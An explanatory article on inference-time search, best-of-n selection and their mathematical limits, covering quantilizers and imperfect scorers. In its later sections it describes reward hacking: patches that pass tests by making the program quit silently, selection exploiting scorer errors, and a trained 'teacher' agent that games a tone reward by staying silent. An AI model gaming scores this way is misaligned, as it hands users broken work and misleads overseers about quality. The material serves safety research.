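# Inference-time search and best-of-n selection: optimizing outcomes without training the model

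## What it means to select outputs by outcome without training

Inference-time search is a way to get better results from a language model after its training has ended. Inference means running a trained model. The operator generates several candidate outputs for one task with the model, ranks them by how well each works or seems likely to work, and keeps the best. In the simplest version, best-of-n, the operator draws n complete outputs, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model, so an operator can add selection, strengthen it by drawing more samples, or switch it off.

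The scoring method can matter a good deal, even when the model that writes the solutions stays the same. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 hard mathematics problems. The system solved 69.6% of the problems when they took the most common answer as final. It solved 78.2% when a second model, which they had trained to judge each step of a solution, picked the winner from the same pool.

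### How a model writes, and how training on outcomes changes it

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it has an answer, a proof or a program. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because each draw is random, the same request can yield a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and selection depends on that variety.

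A model also takes actions by writing text. A program around the model, usually called a scaffold, looks for commands in the output, runs them and appends the results, and the model continues from the longer text. A model running in such a loop is an agent. The scaffold can be simple. For the bug-fixing tests in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, it offered two tools, one for running shell commands and one for replacing strings in files.

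A base model has been trained only to predict existing text. Its developer adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability, and never rewards the model for the results of what it writes. Given a bug report, a base model writes the sort of text that tends to follow bug reports in its training data, so if mediocre fixes are common there, it will often write one.

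In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt a task many times and scores the results, such as by whether the tests passed or the final answer was right. An algorithm then changes the weights so that the token sequences in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. After many rounds over many tasks, the model's first output, without any selection, has moved toward whatever scored well, and the new tendency can show up on tasks that nobody scores. Selection can use the same score, but it chooses among outputs without changing the weights, so the old behaviour returns as soon as the operator removes the scorer.

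Real systems do not always fall clearly on one side of this distinction. Lightman and colleagues started from the base version of GPT-4, which was pretrained only on next-token prediction, and did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. But they trained it for one pass on sample solutions that had reached the correct final answer. They intended this to teach the model a line-by-line format, not new skills, but training on solutions filtered for correct answers is still a small amount of training on outcomes.

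A developer might want to avoid outcome-based training because of its side effects. For example, Lightman and colleagues note that in logical reasoning, models trained only on final results regularly reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. One question for such a developer is how much goal-directed behaviour selection adds to a model that never had outcome rewards, where goal-directed behaviour means behaviour that changes with circumstances so as to keep bringing about a particular result. Another is whether to limit selection as well once the model is in use.

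### One bug, four procedures

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes whenever it opens an empty file. The program's repository contains its code and unit tests, which are short programs that each run one piece of the code and check the result. A proposed change to the code is called a patch. Researchers usually measure bug-fixing systems on SWE-bench, a benchmark that grades each patch by running tests from the repository, including some the system never sees. The percentages below are the shares of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, its 500-problem version.

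Any procedure for fixing the bug has a proposer, the fixed model that writes the candidate patches or actions. Most also have a scorer that ranks the candidates, such as unit tests, a second model or a person. A selection rule then makes the choice, for example by taking the top score. Some rules, such as majority voting among the answers, can work without a separate scorer. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes an Anthropic post that lists majority voting alongside a second copy of the model and a learned scoring function. The number of attempts determines how many candidates there are to choose from. Something may also persist after the choice, such as altered files or a record of what failed.

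A system that draws a single sample has a proposer but no selection. It takes the bug report and the repository and produces one patch, which the user gets whatever its quality. Producing that patch can still involve plenty of trial and error. In one run Anthropic describes, its updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a script that reproduced the reported fault, edited the source code, reran the script to check the change, and submitted after 12 steps. Some other runs took more than 100 turns. But a single sample is never compared with another attempt. The benchmark's tests graded the patch only after submission, when the grade could no longer affect it.

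Best-of-n starts the same run several times, each from a fresh copy of the repository. For the empty-file bug, ten runs give ten patches. The scorer runs the unit tests on each, and the rule returns the patch that passes the most. The repository's existing tests presumably passed while the bug was there, so they can serve as regression tests, which show whether a patch breaks something else, but they can't show that it fixes the crash. Builders of such systems therefore have a model write new tests. In CodeMonkeys, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, the proposer produces ten pairs of an edit and a test script, and revises each pair over at most eight rounds. The system then runs the model-written tests on the edits, keeps the three edits that pass the most, and uses another model run to choose among them.

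Anthropic used a similar method for the higher of its two published sets of Claude 4 scores. It sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model, without access to the hidden tests, to pick from the rest. Claude Opus 4 rose from 72.5% to 79.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 72.7% to 80.2%, or roughly 35 more problems out of 500 for each. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it sampled. The gain from extra attempts can be modest. *R2E-Gym* (2025), which trains both bug-fixing agents and scorers for them, reports 49.4% with 16 attempts and 51.0% with 26.

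Tree search makes choices before any patch is complete. In *SWE-Debate* (2025), each node of the tree is a state of the codebase, and each edge is a code search, a planning step or an edit that leads to another state. The first branches come from a repair plan that several agents produce by debate. After each action, a value function estimates how well the task will end from the new state and returns a score and a written comment. The program passes both back up the tree, then picks the next branch by a rule that balances branches with good scores against those it has seldom tried. If an edit that merely hides the error message scores badly, the search can return to the code before that edit and try something else. As before, the input is a bug report and a repository, and the output is a single patch.

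The scorer in such a search needs a lot of information because it has to judge unfinished work. In *SWE-Search* (2024), the prompt for the value estimate contains the bug report, the relevant code, the history of actions, all changes so far and any test results, plus the agent's stated reasons if it claims to have finished. *LatentSift* (2026) notes a drawback of this design, which is that scoring every node requires a model call.

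Tree search also requires that the program can return to an earlier state, which is easy when it works in a copy of a repository. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) classifies tasks by whether their actions are reversible. It marks code generation as reversible, web navigation as "maybe", and goal-directed dialogue, such as persuading someone to donate, as irreversible.

Retries in a live repository don't start from a fresh copy. Many teams run their tests automatically whenever the code changes, which is called continuous integration (CI). OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, the documentation for a command-line coding agent, gives "fix the CI failure" as a sample instruction for a run with no person in the loop, and explains that users can build such runs into scripts. A short script can repeat the instruction until the tests pass. The selection rule is then "stop at the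 first success", and the CI tests are the scorer. The third attempt starts with the bug report and the repository as the second attempt left it. If the session is resumed, the proposer also has its earlier transcript and plans, which record what it already tried.

The result is a changed repository, plus any other effects the attempts had. Codex users can roll back changes to files with git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, but git cannot recall an email or restore a customer's deleted data. OpenAI ran into the same problem when it wanted to replay its coding agents' past work for safety testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), replaying is difficult because the agents' tool calls change things outside the conversation and interact with complex production systems. OpenAI therefore built a simulator to stand in for the outside tools.

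### Forecasts and results

Some of these scorers use observed success, a result that comes in after acting, such as a patch running and passing its tests. Others use predicted success, a forecast made before the action or without carrying it out. *R2E-Gym* has a scorer of each kind. One runs model-written tests for the bug on every patch. The other is a model that reads a finished attempt and judges it without running anything. Each did better as the number of attempts grew, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

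A scorer can select well by predicting test results instead of running the tests. *SWE-World* (2026) trains a scorer that writes a predicted test report for each patch. The proposer solved 55.0% of the problems with one attempt and 68.2% when this scorer chose among eight. Two earlier learned scorers reached 59.4% and 59.6% with the same proposer and number of attempts, so the choice of scorer made a difference of nearly nine points. The size of that gap should be treated with some caution, because the comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning scorer.

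Observing outcomes can also miss failures, because a passing test doesn't prove that the bug is gone. A patch that makes the program quit silently on every empty file would pass a test that looks only for crashes, but the user would still be unable to work.

The kind of score available depends largely on whether the action can be undone. An agent that has written ten patches can run each one in a copy of the repository and keep the best. It cannot do the same with ten drafts of an email to a supplier, because a sent email cannot be taken back. It has to predict which draft will get the best reply, or send one, see what happens and try again in a situation that the first email has already changed.

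### Parallel attempts in commercial products

Companies already sell tools that run several attempts in parallel so that one can be selected. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) presented an agent that could work on many tasks at once, but this involved no selection. The following month OpenAI added several attempts at the same task, with the user picking the best approach. It called the feature "Best-of-N" in its announcement, according to the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. Codex users can request up to four attempts, according to OpenAI's 2026 documentation. In December 2025 the code editor Cursor automated the choice. Once all parallel agents have finished, a judge model evaluates their solutions and recommends one, with reasons. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) introduced a paid mode that goes beyond pure selection, since it generates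 many ideas in parallel and may revise or combine them before it answers. Google still offered the mode in February 2026, with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses parallel computation when answering. OpenAI does not say how it combines the parallel results.

Very few of the underlying models are base models. OpenAI says its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and it lists reinforcement learning among the foundations of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026. Google used reinforcement learning to train its model to use the longer, parallel reasoning in Deep Think. Neither company specifies what earned the rewards, but correct answers and passing tests are the usual choice for mathematics and code, so outcome rewards probably shaped most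 of these models before any selection took place. The performance of such a product therefore reflects both training and selection, and a user cannot tell from the finished answer how much each contributed. Measuring what selection adds by itself requires a proposer without that training, so experiments like the one by Lightman and colleagues are more informative here than the newer, much stronger commercial systems.

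## How far best-of-n can move a model from its usual behaviour

Some limits on selection follow from arithmetic alone. They are relative to what the same model would produce without selection, so they hold for both base models and models trained on outcomes. They assume that the attempts are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as when every run starts from a fresh copy of the repository.

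### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability p. Then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call coverage or pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, this chance is 9.6% with ten attempts, 63.4% with a hundred and 99.996% with a thousand. The first few attempts each add about one percentage point, but after several hundred, each extra attempt adds almost nothing.

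The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using a benchmark's average success rate for p gives too high an answer. If a model solves half of the problems 2% of the time and the other half never, its average is 1%, but a thousand attempts at each problem will solve only half of them.

Coverage also includes correct answers that the system generates but doesn't select. If a scorer picked at random among the thousand candidates, the user would still get a correct answer only 1% of the time. Coverage is the upper limit on best-of-n's accuracy, and how close best-of-n gets to it depends on the scorer.

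### No output becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-n can return an output only if the proposer wrote it in one of the n attempts. Let P(y) be the probability that a single attempt produces the output y. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the n attempts produces y is at most the sum of the probabilities for each attempt. So best-of-n returns y with probability at most n × P(y).

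This argument doesn't depend on the scorer, so the cap holds even if the scorer is badly wrong. It also holds for whole classes of outputs. If one patch in a million deletes user data, best-of-100 returns such a patch at most once in 10,000 tasks. Best-of-n also cannot return an output that the proposer would never write.

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of most outputs by much less than the cap of n. All possible outputs can be laid along a line from 0 to 1, from worst score to best, with each output taking up a length equal to its probability. One attempt is then a random point on the line, and best-of-n keeps the rightmost of n random points. The rightmost point lies to the left of position u only if all n points do, which has probability u^n. A very short stretch at position u therefore becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely to be chosen as it would be with one attempt. This factor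 is n at the far right end, but with n = 10 it is about one fiftieth in the middle.

### The KL divergence, and why the usual formula is only an upper bound

KL divergence measures the whole shift as one number. For each output drawn from the new distribution, we divide its new probability by its old one and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over many draws, in units called nats. Since best-of-n never multiplies a probability by more than n, its KL divergence from the proposer can't exceed log n.

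Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over the positions where the rightmost point can fall gives a tighter limit. At position u the logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u for the rightmost of n random points is −1/n, so the limit is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 4 that is 1.39 − 0.75, or 0.64 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats, so 250 times as many candidates move the distribution only about nine times as far by this measure.

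Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n, though many papers have used it as the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good one with probability 1 − 1/2^n. Since that probability can only rise from 50% towards 100%, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

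The formula is exact for points on the line, but all points in the same stretch represent the same output. A second copy of an output gives the system nothing new to choose from, and grouping points into outputs can only lower the divergence. Beirami and colleagues show that, if no two outputs have the same score, the formula exceeds the actual divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. This excess is tiny when n is modest and the model writes long texts that it would almost never repeat word for word. For yes-or-no questions or short numerical answers, the formula can be far too high.

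They also show that the win rate, or how often the selected output scores better than a fresh single attempt, is at most n/(n + 1). Each of the n + 1 independent attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one wins with probability 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties.

| Attempts (n) | Coverage if p = 1% | Largest possible increase in any output's probability | KL divergence at most (nats) | Win rate at most |
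| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.9% | 4 times | 0.64 | 80% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10 times | 1.40 | 91% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100 times | 3.62 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1,000 times | 5.91 | 99.9% |

After ten attempts, the win rate has little room left to rise, but the chance of having found a rare success has barely started to rise. An operator needs only a few samples to get somewhat better prose, but hundreds to get a proof that the model finds once in a hundred tries.

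### Stopping at the first candidate that passes

With a unit test or a proof checker, an operator often needs only a candidate that passes, not the best one. Suppose the system draws candidates until one passes and returns that one. Let p now be the pass rate. The system returns a particular passing output y on attempt k if the first k − 1 candidates fail and the next one is y, which has probability (1 − p)^(k−1) × P(y). Summing over all k gives a total probability of P(y)/p.

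The result is the proposer's own distribution conditioned on passing. Failing outputs drop out, and every passing output becomes 1/p times as likely. If the operator gives up after n attempts, the increase is slightly smaller and never exceeds n or 1/p. At a pass rate of 1%, no output becomes more than a hundred times as likely, even if the operator allows a million attempts. The KL divergence levels off at log(1/p), which is 4.6 nats at that pass rate. The example with two outputs is the same case with a pass rate of one half.

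This rule also leaves the proportions among passing outputs unchanged. Suppose that 1% of the proposer's patches for the program that crashes on empty files pass the test, and that a tenth of those just make the program quit silently. Stopping at the first pass returns one of these fake fixes 10% of the time, no matter how many attempts the operator allows. If a graded scorer instead ranks the fake fixes slightly above the real ones, best-of-1,000 returns a fake whenever it has drawn one. This happens 63% of the time, and the probability rises with n.

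However, the 1/p cap gives little protection on hard problems. If one candidate in a million passes, the rule can make an output a million times as likely. When real solutions are that rare, a large share of the passing outputs may be wrong.

### The same target as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting version. The training objective is then the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal solution is the exponentially tilted distribution, which multiplies the original probability of each output, P(y), by exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the output's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

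If P* is the tilted distribution and Z is the rescaling constant, then r(y) = β log(P*(y)/P(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the training objective gives β log Z − β × KL(Q‖P*) for any candidate distribution Q. The first term doesn't depend on Q, so the objective is highest when Q equals P*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives a similar proof and treats the original model as a Bayesian prior that the reward updates.

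For a pass/fail reward of 1 or 0 and an original pass rate of 1%, the tilted distribution passes 7% of the time at β = 0.5, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, it approaches the original distribution conditioned on passing, which is exactly what sampling until the first pass produces. So with a pass/fail reward and a weak penalty, the target of training is a distribution that an operator can already sample from by retrying until an output passes.

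Graded rewards need a different selection rule. In soft best-of-n, the system draws n candidates and picks one at random, with weights proportional to exp(r/λ). The temperature λ plays the same role as β. A very high λ gives an ordinary sample, and a λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the method and proves that the divergence between the tilted distribution and the method's approximation of it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.2, a thousand candidates guarantee a divergence below 0.04 nats. With λ = 0.1, the same guarantee takes about 150,000 candidates, because the target puts more weight on high-reward outputs that a small sample may not contain.

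Ordinary best-of-n has only one adjustable parameter, n, and it can miss the best trade-off between reward and divergence. In an example with three possible outputs, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that best-of-n falls short of the tilted distribution until n reaches about 50.

### What training can do that a bounded n cannot

If the proposer produces an output once in a billion attempts, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a million tasks. The tilted distribution has no such limit, and puts most of its probability on that output if the reward for it is high enough relative to β. Training can make the output likely in stages, because each round samples from the model that the previous round updated, which produces outputs one step closer to it more often. This works only if intermediate outputs that earn reward are common enough to be sampled.

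Selection can compound in the same way when a developer trains on its results. In distillation, a developer trains a model on selected outputs so that it produces such outputs without selection. Beirami and colleagues mention that developers used best-of-n outputs to further train Llama 2, an earlier model from Meta. If a developer distils best-of-1,000 perfectly and repeats the process from the new model, the cap relative to the original model becomes a million, and after a third round, a billion. A rule that limits n at deployment would therefore not limit much if the operator could also train on the selected outputs.

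The cap of n is also stricter than a limit on KL divergence, because KL is an average and a rare output contributes little to it. Suppose a developer limits a trained model to a KL divergence of one nat from its starting point. Training could still raise the probability of a single output from one in a million to nearly one in ten. Best-of-6 also has a KL divergence of at most about one nat, but it can raise the same output's probability to only six in a million. Two systems with the same KL divergence can therefore have very different risks from rare outputs.

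Neither best-of-n nor training with a KL penalty can produce an output to which the original model gives zero probability. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) assumes this for penalised training. The limit rules out very few outputs, since language models usually give some tiny probability to almost any string of tokens.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a way of choosing actions with a cap of this kind built in. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected utility, which is the score the designer wrote down, and picks at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. Taylor worried that a maximiser would find actions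 that score well only because the score leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it crashes the market.

Picking from the top fraction q makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so if harm is never negative, expected harm also rises by at most a factor of 1/q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, does at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harms are.

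The same proof works for best-of-n with n in place of 1/q, so best-of-10 has the same guarantee as a 0.1-quantilizer. The quantilizer's average pick is better, at the 95th percentile of the base distribution compared with about the 91st for best-of-10. Taylor proved that no other strategy within the same cap achieves a higher expected utility. Returning the first output that passes a test also acts as a quantilizer, with q equal to the pass rate. An operator with a graded score can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by sampling enough outputs to estimate the 90th percentile and then returning the first new sample above it.

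Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, showed that the guarantee is useful only if the effects that the score leaves out can't be enormously good, though they may be very bad. Otherwise a quantilizer can lose large unscored benefits by dropping low-scoring actions. For example, suppose some of a team's slower patches also close security holes that no test measures. A selector that favours speed will discard them, and users will lose a benefit that the base distribution provided. If unscored effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

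Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a two-dimensional hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. The reinforcement learners exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on true performance. However, only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation, and only in the hopping task. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey trained the quantilizers to copy the top-scoring demonstrations, which only approximates a true quantilizer, so these results are better evidence about practical versions than about the theorem.

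### When the base distribution is not safe enough

All of these guarantees cap harm at a multiple of what the base distribution would cause. If a company runs a million tasks a day and the proposer alone would cause about one serious failure a day, best-of-100 could cause as many as a hundred.

The operator needs to know the base rate to choose n sensibly, but the rates of rare failures are hard to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks takes about three million samples without a failure, and a reliable way to detect one. The samples must also come from the situations the system will encounter in use. If the proposer has already had outcome-based training, its base rate for the failure may be higher, and the cap then applies to that higher rate.

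Correlated decisions are a harder problem. Suppose human traders place a large sell order one day in ten. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks selling as the best action will sell every day, which is ten times as often. If it manages a thousand accounts, they all sell on the same day, which independent human traders would practically never do. Each decision stays within the tenfold cap, but together the sales cause a crash. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

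If harms add up across decisions, the guarantee still holds, because each term in the sum is at most 1/q times as large. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to tasks with many steps under an assumption of this sort, with an unknown penalty in the reward at each step, and gives an efficient algorithm to find the policy. That doesn't help with the thousand accounts, where the harm depends on what happens jointly. There the operator would have to apply the cap to the whole set of decisions at once. Within a single task, the caps also multiply if the system selects at every step.

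### When the base distribution only imitates safe people

A model trained to imitate people might do something harmful that those people never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that staying close to the imitator therefore does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

Training on human text reduces the KL divergence from the humans to the model, which heavily penalises the model for giving low probability to things people do but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to things people never do. Suppose no human in the data would ever wipe a customer's database, but the model would do so once in 10,000 tasks. By the measure used in training, the model is an almost perfect imitator. A system that behaves exactly like the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the humans. If wiping the database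 scores well, best-of-1,000 would do it in almost 10% of tasks, which is still within the limit that best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely.

Cohen and colleagues then show that an ideal imitator will have such gaps in new situations. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis that has predicted people well so far has a variant that predicts the same behaviour until some event E happens, and whatever maximises the score after that. If E has never happened, both versions fit all the data equally well, so the evidence can't rule out the variant. The variant starts with less weight only because its program is longer, and each extra bit halves the weight. If the addition takes 20 bits, the variant keeps about a millionth of the original hypothesis's weight.

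A reinforcement learner with a KL budget can exploit that. It waits for E, uses about 14 nats of the budget to make the switch nearly certain, and then maximises the score while adding almost no further KL divergence, because an imitator that has seen the switch predicts that the maximising will continue. More training data helps very slowly, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

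They looked for a milder version of this in a real model. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, Mistral's language model, to simulate a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained the teacher with reinforcement learning to get replies from the student that a separate model would rate as positive in tone. The usual KL penalty stopped restraining the teacher once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, so they instead capped its KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

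With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward every time. The agent used most of its budget early on to get into this pattern, and staying silent after that used very little. With 10 nats it did the same thing less reliably. A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to guarantee a behaviour that the base model would show once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's to those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

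How much this matters for best-of-n depends on n. By the upper-bound formula, 10 nats corresponds to about 60,000 candidates and 20 nats to more than a billion, while a typical product draws four or ten. An operator drawing ten candidates is very unlikely to get a switch that has one chance in a million. The choice of n also sets a hard limit, whereas a high enough reward can outweigh a penalty. These are good reasons to think best-of-n with a small n is safer than a long training run against the same scorer. The basic problem remains, though, because a harmful action that the imitator takes once in a hundred tasks could plausibly appear among ten candidates.

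The theorem also may not fully carry over to real models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it concerns an unrealistic learning algorithm and that their experiment confirms only parts of the argument. The silent teacher followed a simple strategy that the base model hadn't ruled out, but the theory also requires strategies with near-maximal reward to be simple in general, which the experiment didn't test.

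They propose changing the imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, a 2021 paper by Cohen and two others, describes an imitator that keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about its demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. With high probability, the true hypothesis stays in the set, and the imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. An action they would never take therefore has probability zero, so best-of-n cannot select it however many samples it draws. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several models trained side by side might approximate it, but they are reluctant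 to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic.

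## Where the scores come from and how selection exploits their errors

The caps in the previous section hold for both good and bad scorers, so they don't assure an operator that the chosen output is right, which depends on the scorer. Most scorers either observe outcomes or learned from them, so outcomes can influence a system through its scorer even when nobody rewarded the proposer.

### Proof checkers and unit tests

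A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic. It isn't trained, and unless it has a bug it never accepts an invalid proof, so drawing more candidates can only help. It can still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement if someone mistranslated the problem into formal language. Comparing a final answer with an answer key is nearly as exact, but keys exist only for problems already solved. The comparison also passes solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

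Unit tests need no training either. A person or a model writes them, and they cover only the cases the writer thought of, so some wrong patches pass. Suppose every correct patch passes and so do 2% of wrong ones. If the system samples patches for one bug until one passes, the chance that the returned patch is correct is s/(s + 0.02(1 − s)), where s is the chance that a single attempt is correct. This is 98% when s is 50%, 85% when s is 10% and 34% when s is 1%. As the previous section showed, allowing more attempts doesn't change these figures. So even with unlimited retries, a model that fixes the bug 1% of the time can't match one that fixes it 40% of the time on its first try. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made this argument about imperfect verifiers in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024).

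Across many bugs, a patch that passes on a later attempt is less likely to be correct, because the easy bugs are mostly fixed early. Suppose the model fixes half of the bugs 50% of the time and the other half never, and 2% of wrong patches pass. Of the patches that pass on the first attempt, 94% are correct. By the eleventh attempt, nearly all the bugs still open are ones the model can't fix, and only about 2% of the patches that pass are correct. If a wrong patch does more damage than an admitted failure, the operator should stop well before then.

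### Reward models trained on final results

Many tasks have no test, so developers train a reward model, which takes a task and an output and returns a score. Its training labels can come from an automatic check. For their outcome-trained scorer, Lightman and colleagues drew 100 solutions to each training problem from the proposer, checked the final answers automatically, and used the results as labels to train a model to predict whether each solution was correct. They did not use these results to reward the proposer.

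For open-ended requests, the labels usually come from people who compare two responses and say which is better. The labels reflect what people think of a response, which may differ from how well it works. For example, a reader can prefer confident medical advice that would do harm if followed.

### Reward models trained on each step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. To train one, Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. A solution's score is the product of the estimated probabilities that each step is correct, so one doubtful step lowers it sharply.

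Outcomes helped produce even these step labels. The labellers saw the correct final answer to each problem. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that an earlier version of the scorer had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because those contained errors the scorer had missed.

Later methods replace the labellers with outcomes. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) has a model continue a partial solution several times and labels the latest step with the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets 0.75. PRIME, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), derives step scores from a model trained only on outcome labels. Such a scorer rates steps by whether they tend to lead to success, so it is close to a value function.

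Lightman and colleagues reached 78.2% by using their step-trained scorer to choose among 1,860 solutions per problem. Their outcome-trained scorer reached 72.4% on the same solutions, only slightly better than majority voting. The step-trained scorer's lead grew with the number of candidates. However, the outcome-trained scorer had learned from about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the step-trained scorer had learned from solutions deliberately selected to be difficult.

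The researchers therefore ran a smaller comparison in which the large step-trained scorer supplied the labels instead of people. They trained small scorers on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Scorers trained on step labels picked correct solutions most often at every amount of training data. Among those trained on a single label per solution, scorers did better with labels from the large scorer than with labels from checking answers. The answer check had labelled some faulty solutions as correct, which explains part of the weakness of outcome-trained scorers. The rest probably comes from what Lightman and colleagues call credit assignment, since a label that only marks a long solution as wrong leaves the scorer to learn where the error is.

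On 234 questions from exams newer than the proposer's training data, with 100 candidates per question, the step-trained scorer got 72.9%, the outcome-trained scorer 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome-trained scorer's small lead over voting came entirely from the competition mathematics questions. In calculus it got 68.9%, compared with 80.0% for voting.

### How well learned scorers transfer

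A learned scorer can do much worse with a different proposer or on different problems. *Math-Shepherd* found that its automatic labels beat the human labels of Lightman and colleagues when the proposer was a version of LLaMA, Meta's open model. It attributed this partly to the human labels covering solutions by GPT-4, which makes different mistakes, and partly to the automatic dataset being four times larger. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) later tested both datasets with other proposers. Most scorers trained on step labels beat majority voting with few samples but lost this advantage as the number grew. With a version of Gemini Pro and 64 samples, voting weighted by a Math-Shepherd scorer got 67.2% on the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues used, the same as plain voting. The later paper's own scorer got 69.4%.

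The most extreme failure appears in *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026), which studies a diffusion model, a type of language model that doesn't write strictly from left to right. An outcome-trained scorer that had learned from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, chose among up to 32 solutions to each of the same 500 harder problems. Its choices were right about 7% of the time, no better than a single attempt, although 54.1% of the problems had a correct solution among the 32. Majority voting was right 17.2% of the time. Selection helped again when the scorer was trained on harder problems. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) likewise found that step scores tracked correctness more closely on the problem sets used to train the scorer than on others.

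### Models as judges

An operator can also ask a general-purpose model to judge the candidates, as Cursor does with its parallel coding agents. This needs no new training data and may work better on unfamiliar problems than a specialised scorer. *PROCESSBENCH* tests whether models can find the earliest mistake in a worked solution, checked against experts' annotations. Existing scorers trained to grade individual steps typically failed on problems harder than those in their training data, and they did worse than general models prompted to criticise each step. However, the benchmark measures how well a model finds errors, which is not quite the same as how well it picks the best of many candidates.

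The judge's training brings outcome information into the system. Most capable general models have been trained with reinforcement learning, so a system that pairs a base model with such a judge isn't free of outcome-based training. The base model still generates every candidate, and the limits on selection still apply, but a model trained on outcome rewards selects the candidate the user gets.

### Over-optimization

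Errors in a learned scorer do more damage as n grows. A larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the scorer badly overrates, like the fake fixes in the previous section, and best-of-n then picks it. Over-optimization occurs when this effect outweighs the benefit of a larger pool, so the score keeps rising while the real result gets worse.

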